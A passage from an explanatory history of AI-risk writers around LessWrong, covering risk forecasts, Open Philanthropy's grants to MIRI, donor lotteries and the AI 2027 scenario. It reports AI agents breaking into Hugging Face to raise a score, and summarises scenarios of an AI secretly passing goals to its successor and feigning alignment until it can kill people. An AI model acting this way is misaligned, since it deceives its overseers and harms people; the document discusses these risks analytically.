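| April 2023 | Humanity irreversibly spoils its future, through AI or otherwise | Within ten years of such AI | 46% |
| Autumn 2023 | AI that could build a Dyson sphere | By 2030; by 2040 | 15%; 40% |
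| 9 September 2026 | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | Within one year; within three years | 4%; 15% |
| 9 November 2026 | AI takeover | If developers build as fast as they can | About 50% |
| 16 November 2026 | AI takeover | Within one year | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| 16 November 2026 | Superintelligence | Within one year, unless the industry slows down | About a third |

Christiano's 22% estimate from 2023 has no time limit, while his 15% estimate from September 2026 covers only three years, so the table does not show a fall in the risk. If he still put the total risk at 22%, about two-thirds of it would have to come before late 2029. More probably, he has raised his estimate of the total and also come to expect the risk sooner.

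The change in his timelines is clearer. In 2023 he gave a 15% chance of an AI capable of building a Dyson sphere by 2030, and in 2026 he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within 12 months. These milestones differ, because an AI could be much better than people at almost everything and still be unable to build a Dyson sphere. Even so, he says the most obvious error in his predictions is that AI has moved much faster than he expected. Yudkowsky, who had argued with him for years about the speed of AI progress, had long expected a more sudden change.

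His one-year estimate may have changed less between September and November than the headlines suggested. "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" could describe 4%, since 4% is four times 1% but 10% is only two and a half times 4%. Other remarks suggest he had become more worried. In those two months, his odds that AI research would keep accelerating rose from about 50% to about two-thirds, though he said he had low confidence in the data behind them.

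## From forum argument to grantmaking, 2015 to 2026

Karnofsky told LessWrong's readers in 2012 that the Singularity Institute's work would probably have no effect. By 2016 he was executive director of Open Philanthropy and helping decide how much money to give the institute, now called MIRI. MIRI's former head, Muehlhauser, worked for him, and Shulman and Christiano advised his staff.

### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

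On 6 September 2016, Karnofsky announced in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he had new views on AI risk, effective altruists and what makes a project promising. He gave his reasons at length in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*.

Karnofsky had known some of these people since 2007. Shulman and Michael Vassar, who later became the Singularity Institute's president, introduced him to Bostrom's argument that reducing existential risk does the most good, and told him AI was an especially important risk. Karnofsky liked the way people in this group argued, but he suspected that this might make him overrate any idea they expressed in that style.

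His main doubt came from his assumption that any very important subject would have a community of people with relevant credentials. Hardly anyone with credentials in AI endorsed the institute, so he inferred that they had strong objections and hadn't bothered to publish them. He guessed that their main objection rested on his own distinction between tools and agents.

In 2013 Karnofsky moved to San Francisco and began meeting people who worked in AI. His impression was that most of their colleagues had no particular argument against the risks, but were uninterested in them or afraid of seeming unserious. The following year Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of machines more capable than people. Karnofsky thought its message was much the same as the institute's, but clearer, and he expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it.

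Instead, the book won much praise. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed that giving machines the right values was a problem, and Karnofsky saw no AI researcher make an argument like his own about tools. Reports from a conference on AI risk in early 2015 convinced him that the strong hidden objections did not exist. He had also learned more about machine learning. It now seemed to him that agents might be easier to build than tools, and that it was very hard to see how a neural network reached its answers.

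He concluded that no academic field had expertise in the subject, and that nobody had clearly thought about it more than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff. He singled out Shulman, whom he found broadly knowledgeable and as critical of his sources as GiveWell tried to be. He also thought MIRI was better run than it had been in 2012. He thought his social circle had played a relatively minor part, and disclosed that he shared a house with Nick Beckstead, a former FHI researcher who had joined Open Philanthropy.

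This is strong evidence against Karnofsky's old assumption, because critics with a decisive objection had good reason to raise it once the book became widely known. It is weaker evidence that the danger is real. If most researchers had barely considered the question, their failure to refute the argument is little reason to believe it. His conclusion also created a practical problem for Open Philanthropy as a funder, because if there were no outside experts, it would have to judge research on AI risk with help from members of the small group doing it.

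### Reviewing MIRI

Open Philanthropy faced this difficulty when it considered a grant to MIRI in 2016. Beckstead led the investigation. MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months that it thought were particularly noteworthy. Four concerned logical uncertainty, one of the problems Dai had left open in 2009, and the fifth concerned how a program can reason reliably about programs like itself.

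Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers were Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them reviewed each of the four results that MIRI had written up. The outside reviewers of the same papers were seven computer science professors and a graduate student. MIRI had not yet written up a fifth result, logical induction, so it presented that work in person to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey, the Open Philanthropy officer responsible for AI. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research plans. Staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

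Christiano had collaborated with MIRI on earlier work. Open Philanthropy asked for papers by newer staff, partly so that he would not be judging his own research.

Most reviewers found the papers technically nontrivial but unimpressive, though one said that few computer scientists could have written the paper on proof-checking software. Open Philanthropy compared the papers as a whole to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. Its advisers generally doubted that MIRI's problems were crucial to safety. They agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy defines transformative AI as AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Deep learning has since produced all the leading AI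 systems, so this objection is now more serious.

MIRI had predicted that, whether or not the work was good, reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had much more time to discuss it. If MIRI was right, an unfavourable review was not strong evidence that the work was poor. Open Philanthropy accepted that its verdict was uncertain but saw no better way to assess progress.

It decided against giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000 for one year instead, about a quarter of MIRI's budget, for several reasons:

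- Its assessment might be wrong. Christiano had thought about these subjects longer than the other advisers, and he tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work.
- MIRI had written in depth about the problem of giving AI the right values as early as 2001, when very few others did.
- MIRI was unusually pessimistic about standard approaches to safety, and Open Philanthropy wanted some researchers in the field to look for ways those approaches could fail.
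- MIRI's senior staff had spent a great deal of time on the review.

MIRI (2016) announced the award as its largest grant to date and its second-largest contribution of any kind.

A year later, Open Philanthropy (2017) gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as the previous grant. A machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety had written a very positive review of logical induction. Nobody of comparable standing had been so enthusiastic about MIRI's work before. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in AI safety by then, so a large one to MIRI would no longer look like a special endorsement. It remained sceptical of the research, given the balance of its advisers' opinions.

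Open Philanthropy was betting on a small chance that the research would prove extremely valuable. For a bet like that, one excellent judge who thinks the work is superb may be a better sign than ten who think it is fairly good. Still, one favourable review is weak evidence against the earlier panel's assessment, and a funder that keeps asking for reviews will eventually find an enthusiastic reviewer.

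The later increases are harder to explain by changes in the evidence. Open Philanthropy's staff described the pros and cons as basically the same as before in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*, while adding $2,652,500 over two years. Open Philanthropy granted another $7,703,750 in 2020. Its four grants for MIRI's general costs total about $14.6 million.

### How earlier funders built fields

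Muehlhauser began at Open Philanthropy as a research analyst, working on subjects that ranged from forecasting to animal consciousness. In one project, he studied how philanthropists had helped young fields grow. He chose the cases in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* partly because they resembled AI safety as it stood in 2016.

Muehlhauser looked most closely at bioethics. American doctors had traditionally handled medical ethics themselves. From the 1960s, heart transplants and scandals over experiments on patients raised questions that most doctors didn't want to spend time on. Theologians and philosophers took them up, and foundations paid for institutes, workshops and university programmes. When government commissions and courts needed advice in the 1970s and 1980s, these scholars were the recognised experts. In 1972, none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required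 a course in medical ethics, but by 1984, 84% of schools required one in medical ethics or bioethics. He estimated that the early funders had spent $10 million to $20 million and had probably played a major role in the change.

A second success was law and economics, which uses economic reasoning to study legal rules. Henry Manne, a legal scholar, raised money for seminars that taught economics to law professors and judges. By 1990, 40% of US federal judges had attended one.

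Muehlhauser also studied two fields that hardly grew: cryonics, which preserves dead people at low temperatures in the hope that future doctors can revive them, and molecular nanotechnology, which proposes tiny machines that would build objects atom by atom. Early advocates of both sought publicity before doing much technical work and disparaged scientists in neighbouring fields, who then tried to keep them out. Open Philanthropy had made a similar complaint in 2016, when it wrote that MIRI's undiplomatic manner had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem. Muehlhauser was unsure how much such quarrels mattered, since the two fields may have failed to grow because their central claims were doubtful.

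Muehlhauser's main conclusion was that funders had already tried most of the obvious methods, such as fellowships, conferences, professorships and research centres, and that these often worked. His sample probably makes them look somewhat too reliable, because he preferred cases with good written histories, and historians are more likely to write about a field that succeeded. He also examined every case quickly except bioethics. A field can grow without doing good, and Muehlhauser noted that people still debate whether the rise of bioethics was a good thing.

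### Choosing governance grants

Muehlhauser later took charge of grants for AI governance, which covers the laws, policies, norms and institutions that affect how people develop and use AI. His *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020) opens with an example of what such grants might achieve. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a study of the security of its nuclear weapons. The researchers briefed two senators, Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who introduced legislation to help the former Soviet states secure and dismantle the weapons. The resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads by 2013.

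It is much less clear what a funder of AI governance should ask for. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the danger, or it might give the lead to countries with lower safety standards. Muehlhauser called this problem "sign uncertainty", because the funder does not know whether achieving a goal would have a positive or negative effect.

He illustrated the cost with a $1 million grant that has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing. Its expected benefit is 40 units, at $25,000 each. If there is also a 30% chance that the grant does 100 units of harm, the expected benefit falls to 40 − 30 = 10 units, at $100,000 each, or four times as much.

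Muehlhauser therefore concentrated on four kinds of work:

- research on how AI might develop and which policy goals would help, such as the work of the research group GovAI
- research and advocacy for goals that he and his colleagues already thought helpful, such as better ways to check that an advanced system will behave as intended
- scholarships and career advice for people who might work on the problem
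- training and advice for governments and companies, for example through the Wilson Center, which ran seminars on AI for congressional staff

Much of this money pays for research or training rather than for promoting a particular law, which makes sense for a funder that can't yet tell good laws from bad ones. The effects are still uncertain, because the people trained may later promote a harmful policy or help build AI faster. Muehlhauser acknowledged some doubt of this kind even about most of the work he admired. He also had no fixed list of goals to support, because his expectations about their effects were still changing.

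Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has greatly increased its spending on AI safety. One count of public grants puts its 2025 total at about $400 million, across 226 grants, and its expected 2026 total at about $1 billion. These figures include technical research and governance. The other funders in the count gave roughly $150 million between them in 2025, with some double counting. *Request for Proposals*, a call for governance projects with a January 2026 deadline, typically offered grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years.

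At this scale, a mistake by one team can affect the whole field. Researchers whom Coefficient Giving turns down have far fewer other funders to apply to than they would in a field with many funders of similar size.

### Shulman's fund and the donor lottery

Shulman advised Open Philanthropy while he was a research associate at FHI. Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism — New Discretionary Fund* (2018) records a $5 million grant in March 2018 to create a fund for him to distribute.

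Open Philanthropy hypothesized that Shulman's first $5 million would do more good than its own last $5 million. It did not claim that he would choose better than its staff in general. A funder that makes its most promising grants first spends its last dollars on the least promising ones, so Shulman only had to improve on those. He might fund studies of when transformative AI would arrive, for example, or better ways to predict which new medicines would succeed. He also recommended grants as one of several "external investigators", and Open Philanthropy's staff discussed his reasoning before deciding on those grants.

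Shulman's other contribution was for people with much less money. It takes about as long to investigate a charity for a gift of $1,000 as for one of $100,000, so someone giving $1,000 can hardly justify 100 hours of research. In 2016 he proposed a donor lottery:

1. Donors pay into a common pot. Someone who puts $1,000 into a pot of $100,000 has a 1% chance of winning.
2. A public source of random numbers determines the winner.
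3. The winner investigates charities and decides where the whole $100,000 goes. The others do no research.

On average, each donor still directs 1% × $100,000 = $1,000. But if a careful investigation takes 100 hours, each can expect to spend only 1% × 100 = 1 hour on it. A hundred donors investigating separately would have spent 10,000 hours in total.

Your chance of directing the money is the same whatever the other donors would do with it, so you don't need to share their taste in charities.

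The lottery makes less sense for someone who wants to support a very small charity. A charity that spends $50,000 a year would probably prefer a guaranteed $10,000 to a 10% chance of $100,000. Donors who leave the research to the winner also get less practice at judging charities.

According to *Announcing the 2017 donor lottery* (2017), Shulman and Christiano ran the first lottery in late 2016. Christiano first offered to back a pot of $100,000 from his own charitable account, but they limited it to the $45,650 that 18 people had paid in, so that one of them was certain to win. Tim Telleen-Lawton, who had contributed $5,050 and so had an 11% chance, won the draw on 15 January 2017. He decided to give $21,000 to a Czech effective altruism group to pay for an organiser. He knew the group because it had hosted two CFAR workshops where he was an instructor, so even a winner with time for research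 found this opportunity through people he had met.

The Centre for Effective Altruism took over the lottery in 2017, and Christiano guaranteed the pot. The lottery later grew much larger. According to the EA Forum's *Donor lotteries*, two winners of the January 2022 draw could allocate $2.5 million.

### Smaller funds

Several other forum writers help decide where money goes. Alexander runs ACX Grants, which supports projects that people propose through his blog, not all of them about AI. *Open Philanthropy*, an index of passages from his posts, includes a progress report on a new drug against parasitic worms. The drug's developers had received a further $1.6 million from Open Philanthropy, a large funder that sometimes supports the same work as ACX Grants.

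Tallinn, one of the Singularity Institute's early donors, pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It started in 2019 and gave about $35 million through 89 grants in 2025, mostly to reduce existential risk from AI. It planned to give between $20 million and $40 million in 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, the forum member who blogs as thezvi, has been one of the people who recommend its grants. In November, Mowshowitz (2026) gave thanks in *AI #196* that people trusted him to distribute "remarkably large amounts of money". He didn't give a figure, and the fund's total includes grants that other people recommended.

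In 2026, Oliver Habryka, who leads the team that runs LessWrong, announced another fund, Lightcone Commons, which expected to distribute about $20 million that year using the same process as Tallinn's fund. Its first donors include Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, who with his wife, Cari Tuna, provides most of Coefficient Giving's money. Christiano may come to influence a larger sum through the board of the OpenAI Foundation. One estimate puts the foundation's 2026 AI safety grants at about $250 million.

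### Funders, advisers and recipients who knew one another

The people on both sides of Open Philanthropy's first grant to MIRI had many connections. Beckstead, who led the investigation, lived with Karnofsky, who took part in the decision. Beckstead had once outlined a paper with Christiano, Shulman and Muehlhauser. Muehlhauser had left MIRI the year before and was on Open Philanthropy's staff, although its account of the grant does not list him among the people whose judgements it reflects. The first donor lottery drew on the same circle, and eight of its 18 participants were current or former staff or advisers of GiveWell or Open Philanthropy.

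Critics worry that grantmakers will overrate their friends' work and find it hard to refuse them money. Shared assumptions could do as much damage as friendship. If everyone who reviews a proposal learned about AI risk from the same few writers, they may all overlook the same mistake.

Open Philanthropy replied in its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* that excluding every applicant whom a staff member knew would mean losing some of its best opportunities. It requires grant investigators to tell decision-makers about relationships that might matter. Under its published rules, investigators keep a list of their financial interests and relevant relationships, including those with family, partners, close friends and former employers, and update it at least once a year. Its lawyers then decide what to do about any serious conflict. They can bring in an independent reviewer, remove the investigator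 from the case, or have the investigator inform the people who approve the grant.

Open Philanthropy used to disclose such relationships publicly alongside its grants. In August 2017 it generally stopped, and it removed most earlier disclosures from its website, partly to protect the privacy of staff and grantees. Telling colleagues about a friendship may help them make a better decision, but outsiders can't check whether the rules worked.

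In a later dispute, critics on the EA Forum objected that a funder's employee had assessed an application from a charity while sitting on its board. They argued that a board member wants the charity to get the money and that a colleague could easily have done the assessment instead. That objection is harder to answer than the one about Christiano's advice on MIRI, because a large funder usually has someone else who can assess a charity, while few people could have replaced Christiano as a judge of MIRI's mathematics.

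The 2016 review is poor evidence of favouritism. Christiano and Steinhardt had both been forum regulars, yet the advisers' doubts led Open Philanthropy to reject the larger grant, and most of the outside academics were also unimpressed. Open Philanthropy gave less public explanation for its later grants to MIRI. In 2019, a committee of staff and trusted advisers set the amount by averaging the sums its members proposed.

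Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* explains that staff had found it hard to understand their largest effective altruist grantees well enough to oversee them properly. They hoped it would help to involve more people through the committee, which ran until February 2022. Staff also warned that individual donors sometimes believed Open Philanthropy had investigated these organisations more deeply than it had. A donor who gave to MIRI because Open Philanthropy did may therefore have been relying on scrutiny that had not happened.

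## Scott Alexander and the argument before a wider public, 2009 to 2026

The other six writers mostly addressed people who already took AI risk seriously. Alexander also reached people who came to read about psychiatry, politics or medical research. He gives away some money through ACX Grants, but he has influenced the field mainly by explaining LessWrong's ideas to people outside it.

### Yvain on the forum

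As "Yvain", Alexander wrote some of LessWrong's most popular essays on common errors of reasoning. *Generalizing From One Example* (2009) begins with a nineteenth-century dispute about whether people can really see pictures in their minds. The scientist Francis Galton surveyed people and found that some saw vivid pictures and others saw none. Each group had assumed that everyone else was like them. Alexander warned readers against making the same assumption about other people's tastes and motives.

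In a 2012 essay, Alexander described what he called the worst argument in the world. His example is someone who objects to a statue of Martin Luther King because King was a criminal. King did break the law, but the word "criminal" makes us think of thieves and muggers, and our reasons for disapproving of them don't apply to him.

Alexander was also an early sceptic of the forum's methods. In *Extreme Rationality: It's Not That Great* (2009), he wrote that they had made his thinking clearer but he could name hardly any practical benefit. Karnofsky raised a similar doubt three years later.

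Alexander ran LessWrong's first reader survey in 2009, which drew 166 replies, and then one every year from 2011 to 2014. The 2011 survey had 1,090 respondents. Slightly more of them chose an engineered pandemic than unfriendly AI as the catastrophe most likely to wipe out most of humanity. Respondents were self-selected, but the result suggests that many regular readers did not share Yudkowsky's priorities.

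### From Slate Star Codex to Astral Codex Ten

Alexander wrote about AI only occasionally on *Slate Star Codex*, the blog he started in 2013. In 2015 he published a collection of statements by Stuart Russell and other established AI researchers who took the risks seriously. The collection answered Karnofsky's earlier concern about the lack of support from AI experts.

Alexander took the blog down in June 2020 because a *New York Times* reporter planned to print his full name. He wrote under his first and middle names and feared that publicity would interfere with his work as a psychiatrist. He returned in January 2021 with *Astral Codex Ten*, on the newsletter platform Substack, and revealed his full name himself.

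### Meditations on Moloch

In "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), Alexander argued that competition can make everyone give up something they all value, even if nobody wants that outcome. The title comes from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, which blames the miseries of modern life on Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice. Alexander used the name for the pressure of competition.

One of Alexander's examples is a lake with 1,000 fish farms, each owned by a different person. A farm earns $1,000 a month in clean water, but its waste lowers every farm's income, including its own, by $1 a month. A filter stops the waste and costs $300 a month to run.

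If every farm uses a filter, each earns $700. If *n* farms don't, a farm without a filter earns 1,000 − *n* dollars and a farm with one earns 700 − *n*. An owner who switches off his filter saves $300 and loses $1 to the extra pollution, so he gains $299 whatever the others do. The other 999 owners lose $1 each. Once more than 300 farms have switched off their filters, even those farms earn less than the original $700, and if all 1,000 do, they earn nothing.

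A voluntary agreement to use filters doesn't solve the problem. If 999 owners keep to it and one breaks it, he earns $999 while the others earn $699, and they are tempted to follow him. A fine of $300 a month would work, because an owner who switched off his filter would then lose $1 more than he saved.

Alexander thought one reason competition had not yet ruined everything was that it still depended on people. An employer who works people to death loses their labor. He feared that technology would remove such limits, for example by making human workers unnecessary. His solution was a superintelligent AI with human values, powerful enough to stop destructive competition altogether.

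The problem with that solution is that the race to build such an AI is itself a competition of this kind. In the race model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had published the year before, teams give up safety to avoid losing. These teams have more reason for caution than the fish farmers, though, because a disaster would also destroy the team that caused it.

The essay also makes cooperation look harder than it often is. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared fisheries and pastures for generations by watching one another and punishing cheats, sometimes without government help. Alexander's farmers can neither punish nor exclude anyone. His example therefore shows that competition can produce a result nobody wants, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

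### The case for newcomers

Alexander's "Superintelligence FAQ" (2016) restated the forum's argument as answers to a newcomer's questions, such as how a program without a body could hurt anyone and why people couldn't just switch it off. In one example, an AI whose only goal is to cure cancer could achieve it by killing every human. Forbidding that solution would not help much, because the programmers would also have to think of every other disastrous one.

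This example is dated in one respect, because today's language models usually interpret a request to cure cancer as the person intended. The remaining worry is that a model may still pursue something else that its training rewarded, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face to get a better score.

### AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published "AI 2027", a month-by-month story of how superintelligent AI might arrive. Alexander's co-authors were Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland, Romeo Dean and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI the year before. They developed the forecasts, and Alexander rewrote the material to make it more engaging.

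The story follows an imaginary American company called OpenBrain.

1. In early 2026 OpenBrain's AI speeds up its research on better algorithms by about half.
2. In January 2027 a new model, Agent-2, triples the original pace. China steals a copy the following month.
3. In March 2027 Agent-3 becomes better at programming than the best human programmers. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, but the overall pace only quadruples, partly because the copies have to share a limited supply of computing power for experiments.
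4. By September 2027 Agent-4 is better at AI research than any person, and its copies make a year's progress every week. It has goals of its own and secretly plans to give its successor the same goals.
5. The researchers find evidence of this, and someone leaks it to the press. A committee of company and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

The scenario has two endings. In one, the committee slows down, and OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 with models whose reasoning people can follow. Humanity survives, but a handful of people hold enormous power. In the other, the race with China continues. The AI behaves well until "it looks like alignment was solved", a line from the scenario that Pinker (2026) quotes in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*. The AI cures most diseases and ends poverty, then kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030.

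The authors didn't predict that all of this would happen on schedule. When they published, they considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median forecasts were somewhat later.

The story depends most on the jump between March and September 2027, when research goes from about four times its original speed to about 50 times. If a tenth of all research time went on waiting for experiments that AI couldn't shorten, research could go no more than ten times faster, even if AI did everything else instantly. A fiftyfold increase requires that share to be 2% or less. The authors expected a superhuman researcher to learn more from each experiment and so need fewer. That is plausible, but in 2025 nobody could measure how many fewer experiments such a researcher would need.

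### How the forecast has held up

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. On the numerical predictions, it estimated that AI had advanced at very roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. For example, the scenario predicted that by mid-2025 AI agents would solve 85% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, but the best published scores that summer were about 75%. The project judged that most of the other predictions were on schedule.

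If events kept to 65% of the scenario's pace, the superhuman programmer due in March 2027 would arrive about a year late, and the superintelligence due in December 2027 would arrive around May 2029. But the scenario's most important assumption is a steep acceleration that doesn't begin until 2027, so a grade for 2025 is little evidence about it. In November 2026, Christiano estimated about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year, a period that ends at nearly the scenario's original date.

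A physicist who blogs as "titotal" criticized the forecasting method in June 2025. Part of the forecast extended a trend in the length of tasks AI could complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In one version, each doubling of that length took 10% less time than the one before. The physicist argued that there was far too little evidence for this acceleration, and that it largely determined the result.

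Suppose the length of tasks an AI can do first doubles in four months, and later doublings take less time. An AI that starts with one-hour tasks needs ten doublings to reach tasks of about 1,000 hours, which takes 26 months. An AI that starts with one-second tasks needs 22 doublings but takes 36 months, so starting with tasks 3,600 times shorter delays the result by only ten months. If every doubling took four months, the two AIs would need 40 and 88 months.

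Lifland accepted several of titotal's corrections and revised the model, but he defended the general shape of the curve. Someone who can manage a two-month project can usually manage a four-month one, so later doublings may require fewer new skills than earlier ones. This is a good reason to think progress on this measure could accelerate, but it doesn't justify 10% or any other particular rate, and the date depends heavily on the rate.

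Other critics have challenged the argument behind the story. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) examines the steps from an intelligence explosion to superintelligence and then to lethal misalignment. It groups "AI 2027" with a book by Yudkowsky and Soares and describes both as claiming that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. That is unfair to "AI 2027", which includes an ending where people survive and keep control.

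### The exchange with Steven Pinker

Alexander's best-known opponent is Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist who has criticised fears of AI since at least 2018. By 2022 the two were arguing by email, along with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and others. Aaronson recalled in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* that he and Alexander were more impressed by GPT-3's abilities, and Pinker by its mistakes.

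On 20 September 2026 Alexander, annoyed by some of Pinker's social media posts, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He called such debates a spectator sport that rewards clever lines and turns a complex issue into a choice between two sides. He praised Alexander's brilliance and integrity but stood by his view that most stories of AI doom are "preposterous", beginning with the paperclip machine.

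Pinker first argues that people who fear superintelligence mistakenly treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals to people to machines and ends in omniscience. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism "good at solving some problems but not others", and it is also limited because it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

Pinker also thinks these people confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. He objects to the assumption that an AI would pursue one goal obsessively, according to *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on the letter from IT之家. He admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not expected companies to release them so recklessly. The dangers he takes seriously are biological terrorism, cyberattacks and poorly controlled AI agents. He recommends careful safety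 engineering, with independent oversight and human control.

Pinker had earlier complained, in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), that the argument strings together one dubious assumption after another. A long chain does lower the odds. If five steps each have an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is about 33%, and at 50% each it is about 3%. But 33% is still alarming, so Pinker has to show that particular steps are unlikely, not only that there are many of them. Alexander put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at one in three in 2023 and one in five in June 2026.

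Alexander replied on 6 October that his argument relies only on the ordinary sense in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. If models keep improving, he argued, they will eventually exceed people, and nobody has given a good reason why progress should stop just before that point. An AI may be much better at some tasks than at others, but if it improves at all of them, it will in time pass people even at its worst ones.

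He also pointed to research that found a common factor behind different mental abilities in rats, primates and birds. Something similar seems to hold for AI. He cited a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in models' test scores. For comparison, he mentioned a 2017 spoof paper which argued that machines could never be larger than people because "size" has several meanings. It may be hard to say whether a tall, thin person is bigger than a short, fat one, but a cruise ship is plainly bigger than either.

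Alexander accused Pinker of having expected progress to stall at each stage since 2019. He recalled that critics in 2022 had emphasized GPT-3's failure to add one trophy to two, which GPT-4 did easily. Alexander's evidence from 2023 is weaker, because Pinker had written "I doubt it will improve exponentially", which doesn't rule out substantial improvement.

On whether AI will become more capable in general, Alexander has the stronger argument, and Pinker partly concedes this in his admission about language models. But Pinker's point about experiments still holds, because a machine can be more intelligent than any person and still have to wait for a drug trial or for a training run on expensive hardware. If such delays are long, the acceleration described in "AI 2027" will not happen, even if machines become as intelligent as the scenario supposes. Hanania, in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*,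 presents an earlier exchange with Pinker about a related possibility, that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns.

In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, Pinker dismissed the idea of a machine with an "alpha-male lust for domination". Readers rightly objected that this does not answer Omohundro's argument, in which a machine seeks control only because control helps with its task.

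A week after his reply, Alexander addressed the suspicion that AI companies invent these dangers to promote their products or keep out competitors. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) cites a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. He adds that the companies' leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies, in some cases before the industry existed. This is strong evidence that the warnings did not begin as marketing. A sincere warning can still benefit the company that gives it, for instance when the resulting rules are too expensive for smaller rivals.

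Pinker published a much longer reply on 23 November and defended his position again four days later on a podcast (Shermer, 2026, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*). By then he and Alexander agreed that careless development of AI was dangerous. Alexander wants more safety research and international agreements to slow AI down, while Pinker thinks predictions of doom don't help with the dangers he takes seriously.

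The real disagreement between Alexander and Pinker is over whether people will get the chance to correct a serious failure. Engineers usually make a technology safe by studying its accidents, which works only if someone can still repair it afterwards. Alexander fears an AI that passes its tests because it understands them and shows its true goals only once nobody can stop it. Pinker considers that too fanciful to plan around. The Hugging Face attack gives each of them some support. The agents did serious harm while pursuing a goal nobody intended, but people discovered what they had done and contained them.

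## Which habits of thought they carried over

In his 2016 account for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky wrote that he had liked how Shulman, Vassar and others from the circle around Overcoming Bias argued. They tried to spell out exactly why they believed things, often with Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. They examined their own thinking, wrote at length and put intense discussion ahead of politeness.

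Four habits appear in both the early posts and the later professional documents, and several of the seven writers still work this way. Each habit also has a plausible source outside LessWrong, so the writers may not have picked it up there.

### Stating beliefs as probabilities

To test the calibration of LessWrong's readers, Alexander asked them in the site's 2011 survey when Newton published the *Principia* and how confident they were that their answer was close. A person is well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.

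From 2014, Alexander used his blog to test his predictions about politics, technology and his own life. At the start of a year he listed them with probabilities from 50% to 99%. At the end of the year he marked each one right or wrong, grouped them by probability, and compared each group's success rate with that probability.

Suppose a forecaster makes 20 predictions in a year, each with 80% confidence. About 16 should come true. If only 11 do, the forecaster was probably overconfident, and if all 20 do, probably underconfident. But with so few predictions, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get anywhere from 13 to 19 right about 96% of the time, so one year's results can reveal only large errors.

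Good calibration doesn't require much knowledge. Anyone who gives each of a hundred coin tosses a 50% chance of heads will be well calibrated without telling us anything. Alexander also chose his own questions, and he could influence the outcomes of some that were about his own life.

People who bet on their claims can lose money by exaggerating. The 2023 LessWrong post *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a user's bet against Vassar that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

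Open Philanthropy used numerical probabilities in its professional reports. Its case for working on AI risk relied on a chance of at least 10% that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years. Muehlhauser gave a 70% confidence interval of 10 to 120 years for human-level AI and called the estimate unstable. He also gave confidence levels for small claims. In a report on insomnia, he was 70% confident that he had missed fewer than five literature reviews of a certain kind, a claim readers could check.

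People could learn to state probabilities as numbers without LessWrong. American weather forecasters had given the public a percentage chance of rain since the 1960s, psychologists had studied calibration since the 1970s, and Philip Tetlock published a long study of experts' political forecasts in 2005. When David Roodman, another researcher for Open Philanthropy, raised his estimate of the chance of an extreme solar storm from 0.33% to 0.70% a decade, he took the figures from a statistical model, as any economist might.

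Giving a number without a model or a track record is more unusual, and closer to what people did on the forum. Muehlhauser published probabilities that cows and chickens are conscious, while admitting that he had little reason to think his judgements on the subject were well calibrated. Readers learn an author's view more precisely from such a number than from a word like "plausible", but the number can also look better founded than it is.

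### Showing how a conclusion was reached

Yudkowsky's post *The Bottom Line* (2007) describes two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The owner of box B hires a clever arguer, who writes at the bottom of a page that the diamond is in box B and then fills the space above with points that support this. Every point may be true, but the arguer would have written the same conclusion wherever the diamond was, so the conclusion is no evidence of where it is. To judge an argument, a reader needs to know how its author reached the conclusion.

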